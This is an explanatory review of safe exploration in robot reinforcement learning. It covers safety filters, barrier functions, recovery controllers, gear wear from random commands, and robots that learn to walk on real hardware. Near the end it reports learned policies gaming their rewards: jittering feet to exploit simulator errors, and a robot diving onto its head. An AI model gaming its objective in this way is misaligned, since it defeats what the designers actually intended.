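Fisac and colleagues created this situation in another experiment, using a lighter quadrotor, which wind affected more, and a wider bound of 2 m/s² either way. The quadrotor began with hand-tuned weights and followed a slow wave up and down. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the ground. The on-board controller used more of the motors' power to keep the aircraft level, which disturbed the vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

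With the basic rule alone, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. The filter relied on a table that no longer described the aircraft.

In a second flight, the computer also checked the model using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives the uncertainty at each point. The computer continually compared the measured acceleration with the predicted one and calculated the probability that the disturbance was within the assumed bound. When this probability fell below a threshold, the safe command took over, even though the table still classified the state as safe. The quadrotor detected the airflow near the floor, retreated, and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

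This check guarantees only that the aircraft will probably not become less safe at that moment. A guarantee for the whole flight would require computing the probability that the bound holds along an entire contour, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

The quadrotor could use the same statistics to revise its safe set during a flight. In an experiment with the first, heavier aircraft, the computer used 10 seconds of data to replace the fixed bound of 1.5 m/s² with its own estimate. The new safe set was too large. The measured disturbances kept coming close to the estimated limits, so the check repeatedly prevented the aircraft from descending. After 20 seconds of data, the computer produced a safe set between the first two in size, and the learner could follow the reference again. The aircraft later flew at heights and speeds that the original safe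 set would have ruled out.

### Correcting a command with a linear prediction

Fisac and colleagues' filter replaces the learner's command completely, usually with an extreme one. Two other filters change the command only as much as necessary, and they need less computation and no table of states.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a small neural network to predict how the commands will affect a safety measurement, such as a temperature, one time step ahead:

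next value ≈ current value + g₁ × a₁ + g₂ × a₂ + …

The a's are the commands. The g's are the effects of one unit of each command, which the network estimates from the current state. If the predicted value is within the limit C, the learner's commands pass unchanged. Otherwise the filter, which they call a safety layer, calculates

λ = (predicted value − C) / (g₁² + g₂² + …)

and subtracts λ × g₁ from the first command, λ × g₂ from the second, and so on. This is the smallest correction, measured by the sum of its squares, that brings the prediction back to the limit.

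Suppose a server rack is at 25 °C with a limit of 27 °C. Slowing one fan by a percentage point warms the rack by 0.3 °C, and slowing another by the same amount warms it by 0.4 °C. If the learner commands a 5-point reduction in both, the temperature would rise to 28.5 °C. The filter computes λ = 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 and cuts the reductions to 3.2 and 2.6 points, which brings the rack to exactly 27 °C. The fan with the stronger effect gets the larger correction. The formula assumes that the commands would exceed at most one limit at a time.

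Dalal and colleagues tested the filter in four simulated tasks, in which a ball had to stay inside a region or a spaceship had to avoid walls. With the filter, the learner never broke a limit in ten training runs per task. When they relied on penalties near the walls instead, a significant share of attempts ended in a violation. The filter also made learning faster. In the spaceship tasks, learning succeeded only with the filter, because without it collisions kept ending attempts before the ship could find its target.

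The count of zero excludes the 1,000 attempts per task that the researchers ran with random commands to collect training data for the prediction network. Each of these attempts ended if the object crossed a boundary. The researchers argue that a real plant would already have records, and a cautious backup controller to stop such attempts in time. But the records need variety, as they did on Google's server floor. When the random command stayed the same throughout each attempt, the network predicted the recorded data more accurately, but the filter worked less well.

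A filter that checks only one step ahead is also risky for anything with momentum. A quadrotor 20 cm above the floor that is falling at 2 m/s drops 4 cm in a fiftieth of a second. A filter that checks only the next height would approve any command, although in the earlier example the aircraft needs up to 57 cm to stop. Dalal and colleagues allowed for momentum by setting the limit slightly inside the real boundary. For the spaceship, the margin was 5% of the corridor's width. On the quadrotor, a 5 cm margin would be enough only below about 0.6 m/s.

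### Limiting the speed of approach

Control barrier functions, which Yang and colleagues used in simulated training, also take momentum into account. Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, define a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Each command must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

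where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h is the quadrotor's height and η is 0.03, the aircraft may lose at most 3% of its height per step. At 50 steps a second, this allows a falling speed of about 2.3 m/s at a height of 1.5 m, but only 0.15 m/s at 10 cm.

Engineers must choose η to suit the acceleration the machine can produce. To obey this limit while descending from 1.5 m, the aircraft must decelerate at up to 3.4 m/s², just under the 3.5 m/s² it can reliably produce. With η = 0.1, the limit would let it fall at 7.5 m/s from the same height, but the required braking would then take more than ten times the available acceleration, so the filter would have no acceptable command to send.

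The simple choice of h also restricts the quadrotor more than safety requires. At a height of 10 cm, the full safe set allows it to fall at 0.84 m/s, more than five times as fast as the simple h does. An engineer could remove most of this extra restriction by setting h to the height minus v²/7, but would have to calculate the safe set first. Cheng and colleagues assume that a valid safe set is available, and say that finding one can take a lot of computing.

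Their filter adds the smallest correction to the learner's command that satisfies the condition. It uses a rough model of the machine and a Gaussian process that estimates what the model leaves out, and it allows for the worst case within the estimate's uncertainty. If no available command satisfies the condition, the filter picks the one that comes closest.

In one test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 57 degrees of upright, and the model overestimated both its mass and its length by 40%. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms stayed within the limit throughout training when they used the filter, but went far beyond it without the filter. In the first attempts, the pendulum leaned close to the limit because only the filter was holding it up. By the end of training, the filter no longer had to correct the algorithms' actions.

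In the other test, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep 2 m from its neighbours. Almost every training run without the filter had collisions, even in the later stages, while runs with the filter had none. One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well, with or without the filter, but it still kept the required distance when the filter was on.

### A recovery controller for a walking robot

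A four-legged robot with 12 joints has far too many states for the kind of table that protected the quadrotor. *SafeExplorer*, published in July 2026, describes a cruder method that doesn't guarantee safety. The designer defines a region around the robot's normal posture using only its height and tilt. When the robot leaves this region, a recovery controller takes over until it returns. The region starts small and widens during training, so the learner gradually gets more freedom.

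The researchers tested this on a simulated Unitree Go1 robot. Over 16 million time steps, equivalent to 44 hours of walking, the robot fell 830 times on average, compared with 17,458 times using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, without a recovery controller. It also ended up with a higher reward, but it still fell about once every three minutes.

Training the learner to avoid falls worked much worse. One algorithm, CPO, had a target of at most 0.05 falls per attempt but ended with nearly one. The quadrotor fell 37,364 times in all, more than twice as often as with the learner that had no safety measure.

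The comparison so far leaves out the 5,469 falls that occurred while the recovery controller was itself being trained by reinforcement learning. If these count as part of a single training run, the reduction in falls shrinks from a factor of 21 to a factor of 2.8. The researchers point out that those falls can take place in a simulator or a controlled rig, and that later runs can reuse the controller. At the end of training, the recovery controller was still in charge about 5% of the time. With it switched off, the robot fell an average of 0.39 times per attempt, and each attempt lasted at most ten seconds.

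A bad recovery controller can be worse than none. The researchers showed this with a different simulated robot, the two-legged Walker2D. They first measured how often each recovery controller could save the walker from a set of 200 states in which it was about to fall. They then used each one during training:

| Recovery controller | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,954 | 848 |
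| Saves 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| Saves 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

With a recovery controller that prevented 72% of imminent falls, the walker fell about three times as often as with ordinary training. The weak controllers took over every time the walker left the region, and the learner made almost no progress at walking, so it probably kept getting into the same trouble. Only three controllers were tested, so the minimum acceptable rescue rate could be anywhere between 72% and 97%, and it may differ for other robots. The researchers recommend measuring the rescue rate before training begins, because a recovery controller's own training score did not predict how well it would work.

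The definition of the region also mattered. An earlier version combined height and tilt in a way that missed many collapses, and 61% of the falls with that version happened in attempts where the recovery controller never activated.

### Learning from commands that the learner did not choose

A safety filter makes it harder to tell which commands worked. When the quadrotor's learner commanded no thrust, the filter sent full thrust and the aircraft survived. An algorithm that attributes the survival to the learner's command will rate no thrust as a good choice. Fisac and colleagues say that the interventions slowed learning early in the flight, because the measurements showed little about what the learner's own commands would have done.

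Cheng and colleagues make the filter's corrections part of the policy. A second network learns to reproduce the corrections from earlier rounds, and the computer adds that network's output to the learner's command. The next round of learning then starts from what the machine actually did, rather than from a proposed command that would have crashed it.

The method in *SafeExplorer* leaves the recovery controller's commands out of the update. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of many factors, which come from the learner's choices, the recovery controller's choices and the robot's physics. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the learner's terms depend on its weights, so the others vanish when the algorithm calculates the effect of changing a weight w:

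change in w ∝ (sum of ∂ log π(a|s)/∂w over the steps that the learner controlled) × total reward

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner chooses command a in situation s, and ∝ means "on average in proportion to". The total reward still includes what happened during the recoveries, so the learner's updates reflect the consequences of leaving the region. A version that treated the recovery controller's commands as the learner's own had 3.4 times as many falls on the quadruped, although its reward was competitive.

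Leaving out the recoveries means the learner gets no direct instruction about what to do outside the region. The researchers therefore added some behaviour cloning of the recovery controller, using only the recoveries that succeeded. This selection was important for a simulated four-legged "ant" whose recovery controller often failed. All ten training runs reached the target reward with the selection, while no version of the method without it did so in more than two runs out of ten.

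The learner may also come to rely on the filter, as it did in Yang and colleagues' simulations, so leaving the filter on is simplest on a physical machine.

### What a safe set costs

The grid is the main obstacle to using Fisac and colleagues' method on complicated machines. With 100 values each for height and vertical speed, the grid has 10,000 points. Describing a quadrotor's full motion takes 12 numbers, so the same resolution would require 10²⁴ points. Engineers can sometimes split a machine into parts that barely affect each other and analyse them separately. The experiment did this by leaving sideways motion to the on-board controller, but the fan caused trouble because it made that separation fail.

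Allowing for larger errors in the model leaves the controller less room to explore. If the engineers in the quadrotor example had allowed for a disturbance of 4 m/s² instead of 1.5, an aircraft descending at 1 m/s would have to start braking half a metre above the floor instead of 14 cm. If they had allowed for more than 5 m/s², no state would count as safe, because full thrust might not hold the aircraft up. Allowing for too little disturbance would bring back the risk of a crash. Although a filter restricts exploration, it doesn't always slow learning. In the simulations by Dalal and by Cheng and their colleagues, it made learning faster because the learner wasted less time on attempts that ended in failure.

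All these filters also depend on prior knowledge in the form of a model, informative recordings or a competent recovery controller. Heim and colleagues tried to learn the safe set without a model of the machine. For each state, their method estimates how large a range of actions would still let the machine avoid failure. A state with many such actions is fairly safe because the controller doesn't have to choose precisely. The estimate improves with each action the machine tries, and the learner avoids actions that seem likely to lead to states with too few safe actions.

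The learner finds out where the safe set ends partly by failing. In simulations of a hovering spaceship and a running leg, about 8% of the trials failed (roughly 20 of 250 for the spaceship and 40 of 500 for the leg). Heim and colleagues recommend the method for machines whose failures are "costly but not critical", such as small legged robots and robots with soft parts.

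## Learning from scratch on a robot built to survive it

An engineer can build a machine whose motors, gears and joints can withstand any command the learner sends. The learner can then start with random commands on the hardware itself, without an expert to copy.

Most research on walking robots trains them in simulation instead of on the hardware. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) calls training entirely in simulation a widely used approach. According to *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learning needs so many trials that doing it directly on a robot is impractical. *The Open Ant* (July 2026) describes a robot that makes learning on the hardware cheaper and less risky.

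### A robot with few ways to damage itself

The Open Ant is a physical version of a four-legged simulated robot that researchers often use to test reinforcement learning algorithms. It weighs 1.2 kg and has a round body 15 cm across. Each leg has one motor at the hip and one at the knee. The body and legs are 3D-printed, and the other parts are sold off the shelf for about $2,200. The Lite version, which uses cheaper motors with plastic gears, costs about $500. The robot runs on mains power, so it never has to stop to recharge.

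The learner sends each joint a desired angle, and a feedback controller in the motor moves the joint there. The joints' limits and the shape of the legs prevent the robot from hitting itself, even when the angles are random. The motors are also large for the robot's size.

The task needs no resets. An overhead camera tracks the robot, and the reward at each step is

reward = (new position − old position) · u

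where u is an arrow of length 1 that points in the rewarded direction. The dot means that only movement along the arrow counts, and movement against it counts as negative. When the robot walks out of a circle with a radius of 30 cm, the computer turns the arrow to point back towards the centre. The robot can therefore walk back and forth indefinitely without anyone carrying it to a starting point. It can even continue on its back if its knees are free to use their full range of 70 degrees either way.

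### Walking within about an hour

The researchers tested two very different algorithms. The simpler one, SARSA(λ), estimates the future reward for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each action, it makes the correction

estimate ← estimate + α × (reward + γ × next estimate − estimate)

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The λ in the name controls how far the algorithm spreads each correction back over earlier actions. Every half second, the robot chose one of eight short leg movements that the researchers had designed after watching animals and other four-legged robots. It chose at random about a quarter of the time.

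The other algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), trains neural networks. It sent new angles to all eight joints every 0.12 seconds, and it rewards variety in the commands as well as progress. SAC starts by sending purely random commands to collect its first data. The researchers cut this period from 5,000 steps (ten minutes) to 2,000 (four minutes), partly because random commands could damage the robot, and the robot learned about equally well with the shorter period. They also narrowed the knees' range to 20 degrees and the hips' to 45, which probably meant the robot could no longer walk on its back.

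SARSA(λ) ran on the standard robot and SAC on both versions. Each of these three pairings had five 80-minute trials, 20 hours in total, and the robot learned to walk in all 15 trials. With SARSA(λ), it reached 2 to 4 cm per second within about an hour. With SAC, it moved around more and caught its legs in its own cables more often, so a person had to pause the trial and free the robot.

The robot learned to walk "from scratch" in that the algorithms had no experience of walking. But the researchers had first tried 100 combinations of settings for SARSA(λ) in a simulator, ten times each, and they also used the simulator to check their changes to SAC. Much of the trial and error needed to find a method that works within an hour therefore took place in simulation, where it could not damage a real robot.

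### What broke and what overheated

Many parts failed during the robot's development. The feet wore down, so the researchers covered them with rubbery printed socks. A hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked from accumulated stress, the outer shell split, and the gears in one of the cheaper motors wore down. The researchers redesigned or reinforced the weak parts.

One fault that was harder to find made the robot repeatedly lose communication with the computer for a moment during long runs. An oscilloscope showed that the supply voltage dropped briefly each time, apparently because vibration was shaking the power plug loose. The researchers fixed this by wiring the supply directly to the control board.

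A leg also broke during one of the learning trials. This was much less serious than it could have been because the leg was a printed part that anyone in the laboratory could replace. The researchers repaired it within ten minutes and continued the trial. The paper's captions are inconsistent about whether SARSA(λ) or SAC was running when the leg broke. According to one, a screw was missing, which may have put extra load on the leg.

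Motors can also fail by overheating. *The Open Ant* estimates the torque that a knee must supply to hold the robot up as

torque = (m × g / n) × L × sin θ

where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity, n is the number of legs on the ground, L is the length of the lower leg and θ is its angle from vertical. With two legs on the ground, a lower leg of 16 cm and an angle of 45 degrees, each knee needs about 0.66 newton-metres. The motor can supply 0.82 continuously. The Lite is lighter and needs only 0.54, but its motor can supply only 0.28. (The calculation for the standard robot uses a different version of the knee motor from the one in the design table, so the real margin may differ.)

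The Lite's motors can briefly produce 1.4 newton-metres, so it can still walk. But a motor's torque is proportional to its current, and the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current. At almost twice its continuous torque, the Lite's motor produces about 3.7 times as much heat as it can get rid of. The standard robot's motor produces only about two-thirds as much heat as it can get rid of.

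In one test, the researchers loaded each robot so heavily that its joints could not move while the motors kept pushing. One of the Lite's knee motors reached its limit of 72 °C and shut down after about 30 minutes. The standard robot's motors ran for the full hour, and metal heat sinks kept them below their limit of 80 °C. Heat sinks did little to cool the Lite's motors, probably because their plastic cases insulate them. The Lite still completed all five learning trials, which put less load on its motors than this test did.

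### Why rapid random commands wear out gears

LEO, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology, had less robust motors. Its designers had also expected it to learn from scratch, so they gave it foam padding and elastic couplings between the motors and the limbs. It could walk for more than eight hours with a preprogrammed controller, but when it learned from scratch, its gearboxes failed after about five minutes. Meijdam (2013), in *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, investigated how much of this damage came from the random commands.

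The teeth of two gears never fit together perfectly. When the motor reverses, it turns freely across a small gap before the teeth meet again on the other side. It speeds up as it crosses the gap, so the teeth collide. In Meijdam's simpler model, the peak torque on the gear is

peak = T + √(T² + 2 × T × k × θ)

where T is the motor's torque, θ is the width of the gap in radians and k is the stiffness of the parts beyond it. With a gap of 0.01 radians and a stiffness of 264 newton-metres per radian, a full reversal at 3.2 newton-metres puts a peak of 8.4 on the gear. A reversal at a third of that torque gives a peak of 3.7.

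Metal fatigue makes this difference more important. In the formula Meijdam used for the aluminium gears, the number of impacts a tooth survives falls with roughly the 3.8th power of the stress. One reversal at full torque therefore uses up as much of the gear's life as about 24 reversals at a third of that torque.

Meijdam tested the effect of reversals on the same type of motor that LEO uses. The motor swung a 500-gram weight on a short arm. Every twentieth of a second, a computer chose one of seven voltages at random, from full power one way to full power the other. These random choices would switch the motor directly from one direction to the other at about 37% of the steps. Three gearboxes failed after an average of 3.4 hours, or about 240,000 commands.

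In a second test, the voltage could change by at most one level at a time, so every reversal passed through zero and began at a third of the motor's maximum torque. Two gearboxes were still working when Meijdam stopped the test after more than 17 hours. The motor settled at about 55 °C, compared with 75 °C under the unrestricted commands, although the average size of the commanded torque was almost the same.

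The gearbox tests confirmed that limiting the changes protects gears, but did not explain why LEO failed so quickly. The test gearboxes lasted about 40 times as long as LEO's, despite a higher voltage and a stiffer connection. Meijdam concluded that random motion caused only a small part of LEO's failures. Falls and footsteps may have done more damage, since LEO had to fall about 5,000 times to learn a stable walk.

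### Smoother exploration

An engineer can smooth a learner's commands with a low-pass filter, which sends the motor a weighted average of the new command and earlier ones. The filter makes learning harder because the same command in the same situation can have different results, depending on the earlier commands. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) found in simulation that such a filter slowed learning for a four-legged robot.

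Another solution is to make the random part of the command smoother. Learning algorithms commonly add a fresh random number to the policy's command at every step. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate the random part from the robot's situation:

command = policy(s) + noise(s)

Here s is the robot's situation, and noise(s) is a function whose random weights stay fixed for several steps before the computer draws new ones. While the weights are fixed, similar situations get similar noise, so the noise changes only as fast as the robot's situation does. Drawing new weights at every step would bring back the usual jitter, while keeping them too long would leave the robot with little variety to learn from.

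The researchers tried both kinds of noise on a humanoid robot's flexible neck, which uses four tendons to move. They had to stop the test with ordinary noise early because the rapid changes were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. With the smoother noise, the controller learned for two hours and moved the neck to its target positions with average errors of 2.7 mm and 2.9 degrees. A policy trained with a low-pass filter was similarly accurate but almost twice as jittery.

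In four simulated walking tasks, Raffin and colleagues measured wear by the average squared change between consecutive commands. Redrawing the noise function every eight steps reduced that change by between 15% and a third. Performance was slightly better than with ordinary noise in three tasks and slightly worse in the fourth.

Smooth commands can also do harm. In *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017), a simulated LEO learned to walk with several exploration methods. These are averages over 50 runs:

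| How the learner chose its commands | Gears worn out | Falls | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-known command, but random 5% of the time | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| Always the best-known command | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| Smooth noise 5% of the time | 63 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| Smooth noise all the time | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| Random 5% of the time, changes limited to one level | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
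| Smooth noise all the time, best-known command within one level of the last | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

Limiting the changes saved nearly all the gears, partly because the learner's own choices were jerky. The learner wore out 69 gears even without deliberate exploration, and 55 when the limit applied only to the random commands. Smoothing only the exploration may therefore fail to prevent most of the damage.

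The limit also increased the number of falls. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that it stops the robot from reversing a motor immediately, which the robot sometimes has to do to avoid falling. Constant smooth noise led to the best walking but also by far the most falls. This fits what Amodei and colleagues suspected, that exploration that keeps going in one direction can be more dangerous than jitter.

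The best method therefore depends on which part of the robot is most fragile. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend limiting the changes on LEO, whose aluminium gears break more easily than its padded body. They note that hardened steel gears would tolerate more reversals, so fitting them could also solve the problem. Their count of worn gears leaves out the damage from falls, which they could not estimate from the simulation.

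### The case for learning on the machine

*The Open Ant* compares learning on the robot with the usual method of training in a simulator. The researchers trained thousands of policies with SAC in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13 hours each, without varying the simulated physics. They then chose ten policies that moved at 13 to 23 cm per second in simulation and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes.

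All ten policies made the robot walk in the right direction, but their ranking changed, and the one that was fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot. An engineer who trains thousands of policies and picks the one with the highest simulated score may therefore not get the one that works best on the robot. Domain randomisation might have made the ranking more reliable, but the researchers did not test it.

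Some earlier policies had scored well by jittering the feet rapidly, which moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one. The researchers adjusted the simulated contact between the feet and the floor until jittering no longer worked. A learner on the real robot cannot exploit simulator errors, because its reward depends on how the real robot moves.

A learning controller can still exploit a badly chosen reward. In early experiments by Smith and colleagues, a real robot learned to dive onto its head. The reward measured speed in the direction the robot was facing, and a robot that tips forward faces the ground as it falls, so diving earned reward. The researchers corrected this by rewarding only horizontal movement.

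The other argument for learning on the machine is that machines change. The Open Ant's feet wore down, and its walking ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which altered the friction. A designer is unlikely to foresee such changes or simulate them accurately. A learner that keeps practising can adjust to new changes, while a policy with frozen weights can cope only with those its training covered.

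In some runs, as the robot continued learning, its performance suddenly fell almost to zero and later recovered. This happened both on the real robot and in simulation, in one case after about 40 simulated hours, and the researchers have not explained why. A temporary loss of skill does little harm to this robot, but a machine that must keep its balance to survive might fall and be damaged before it recovered.

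### A soft robot with half its supports cut

In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025) tested adaptation to much more severe damage. Their robot is a six-sided platform on six flexible 3D-printed struts. A motor twists each strut to make it longer or shorter, and the robot tilts the platform to keep a sliding puck in the centre. It learned the task on the hardware in about 15 minutes, without a simulator or previous data.

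Halfway through some training runs, the researchers cut three of the six struts with bolt cutters. In others, they made three struts buckle by overextending them. Training continued without a reset, and in both cases the robot finished with almost the same accuracy as an undamaged one. Each comparison used five runs. The cut struts still partly worked, and the task needed only two directions of tilt from six motors, so the robot had capacity to spare.

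Ordinary use also changed the struts. After about 80 hours, one was 12 mm shorter than a new one and extended about 12% further for the same motor turn. The platform ran for more than 80 hours in total without an unplanned breakage. Avtges and colleagues mention that broken actuators complicated the 20-hour training of an earlier soft robot arm, so softness alone does not guarantee durability.

A robot can also stay intact and still fail to learn. Walls kept the puck from falling off the platform, but the puck could get stuck in a corner, and then the learner received almost no new information. This became a serious problem when the robot had to balance the puck at points all over the platform. Avtges and colleagues solved it by setting the first targets near the centre and gradually spreading them outwards. Without this, the robot could not learn the task reliably.

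### Small, cheap and slow robots

The Open Ant is one of several robots that learned to walk on real hardware. *RealAnt* (Boney, Sainio and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar robot, which cost about €350 in materials and learned to walk from less than ten minutes of experience. The paper says that existing platforms were either very expensive or "unable to handle the abuse of exploratory controls".

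Smith and colleagues used a more capable commercial robot, the Unitree A1, which has 12 motors. It began with about one minute of random commands and learned to walk in 20 minutes. It did so in all four runs on flat ground and on four other surfaces, including a lawn and a hiking trail. The algorithm updated its reward estimates 20 times after every command, so the robot learned more from each movement and spent less time moving badly.

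The A1 was not built to survive learning from scratch, so the researchers put foam mats on the indoor floor and fitted the robot with a protective shell. They also allowed each joint to move only 0.2 to 0.4 radians (11 to 23 degrees) from its usual position, and chose a starting posture that led to fewer failures. In simulation, the robot made no progress without the joint limits. A policy trained earlier stood the robot up after each fall.

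In *DayDreamer* (2022), the same kind of robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk within an hour, without resets. The learner built a model of the robot from its experience and also practised on the model's predictions, so the real robot had to make fewer movements.

These results show that a real robot can learn at least simple walking in a practical number of trials. The risk of damage is harder to dismiss because it increases quickly with the robot's size. A robot twice as long, wide and tall weighs eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy, but the cross-sections of its limbs are only four times as large. It also needs 16 times the torque to stand, according to the formula for the Open Ant's knee, while its motors would weigh only eight times as much if they grew in proportion.

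If the Open Ant's legs give way and its body drops 10 cm, the impact energy is about 1.2 joules. If a 50 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops 80 cm, the energy is about 390 joules, over 300 times as much. Padding would have to absorb that energy in every fall, and thousands of such falls would destroy most humanoids. LEO shows that even a small, padded robot may not survive if its gears are too weak.

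Being slow and stable also helps. At 4 cm per second, the Open Ant takes 15 seconds to cross its circle, so a person has time to step in when the cables tangle. It stands on four legs, so a useless command usually leaves it sitting on the floor, whereas a helicopter would crash.

*The Open Ant* acknowledges that making more complex robots tolerate random exploration could take much more effort. The researchers considered a humanoid walking task early in the project, but it would have required frequent resets by hand.
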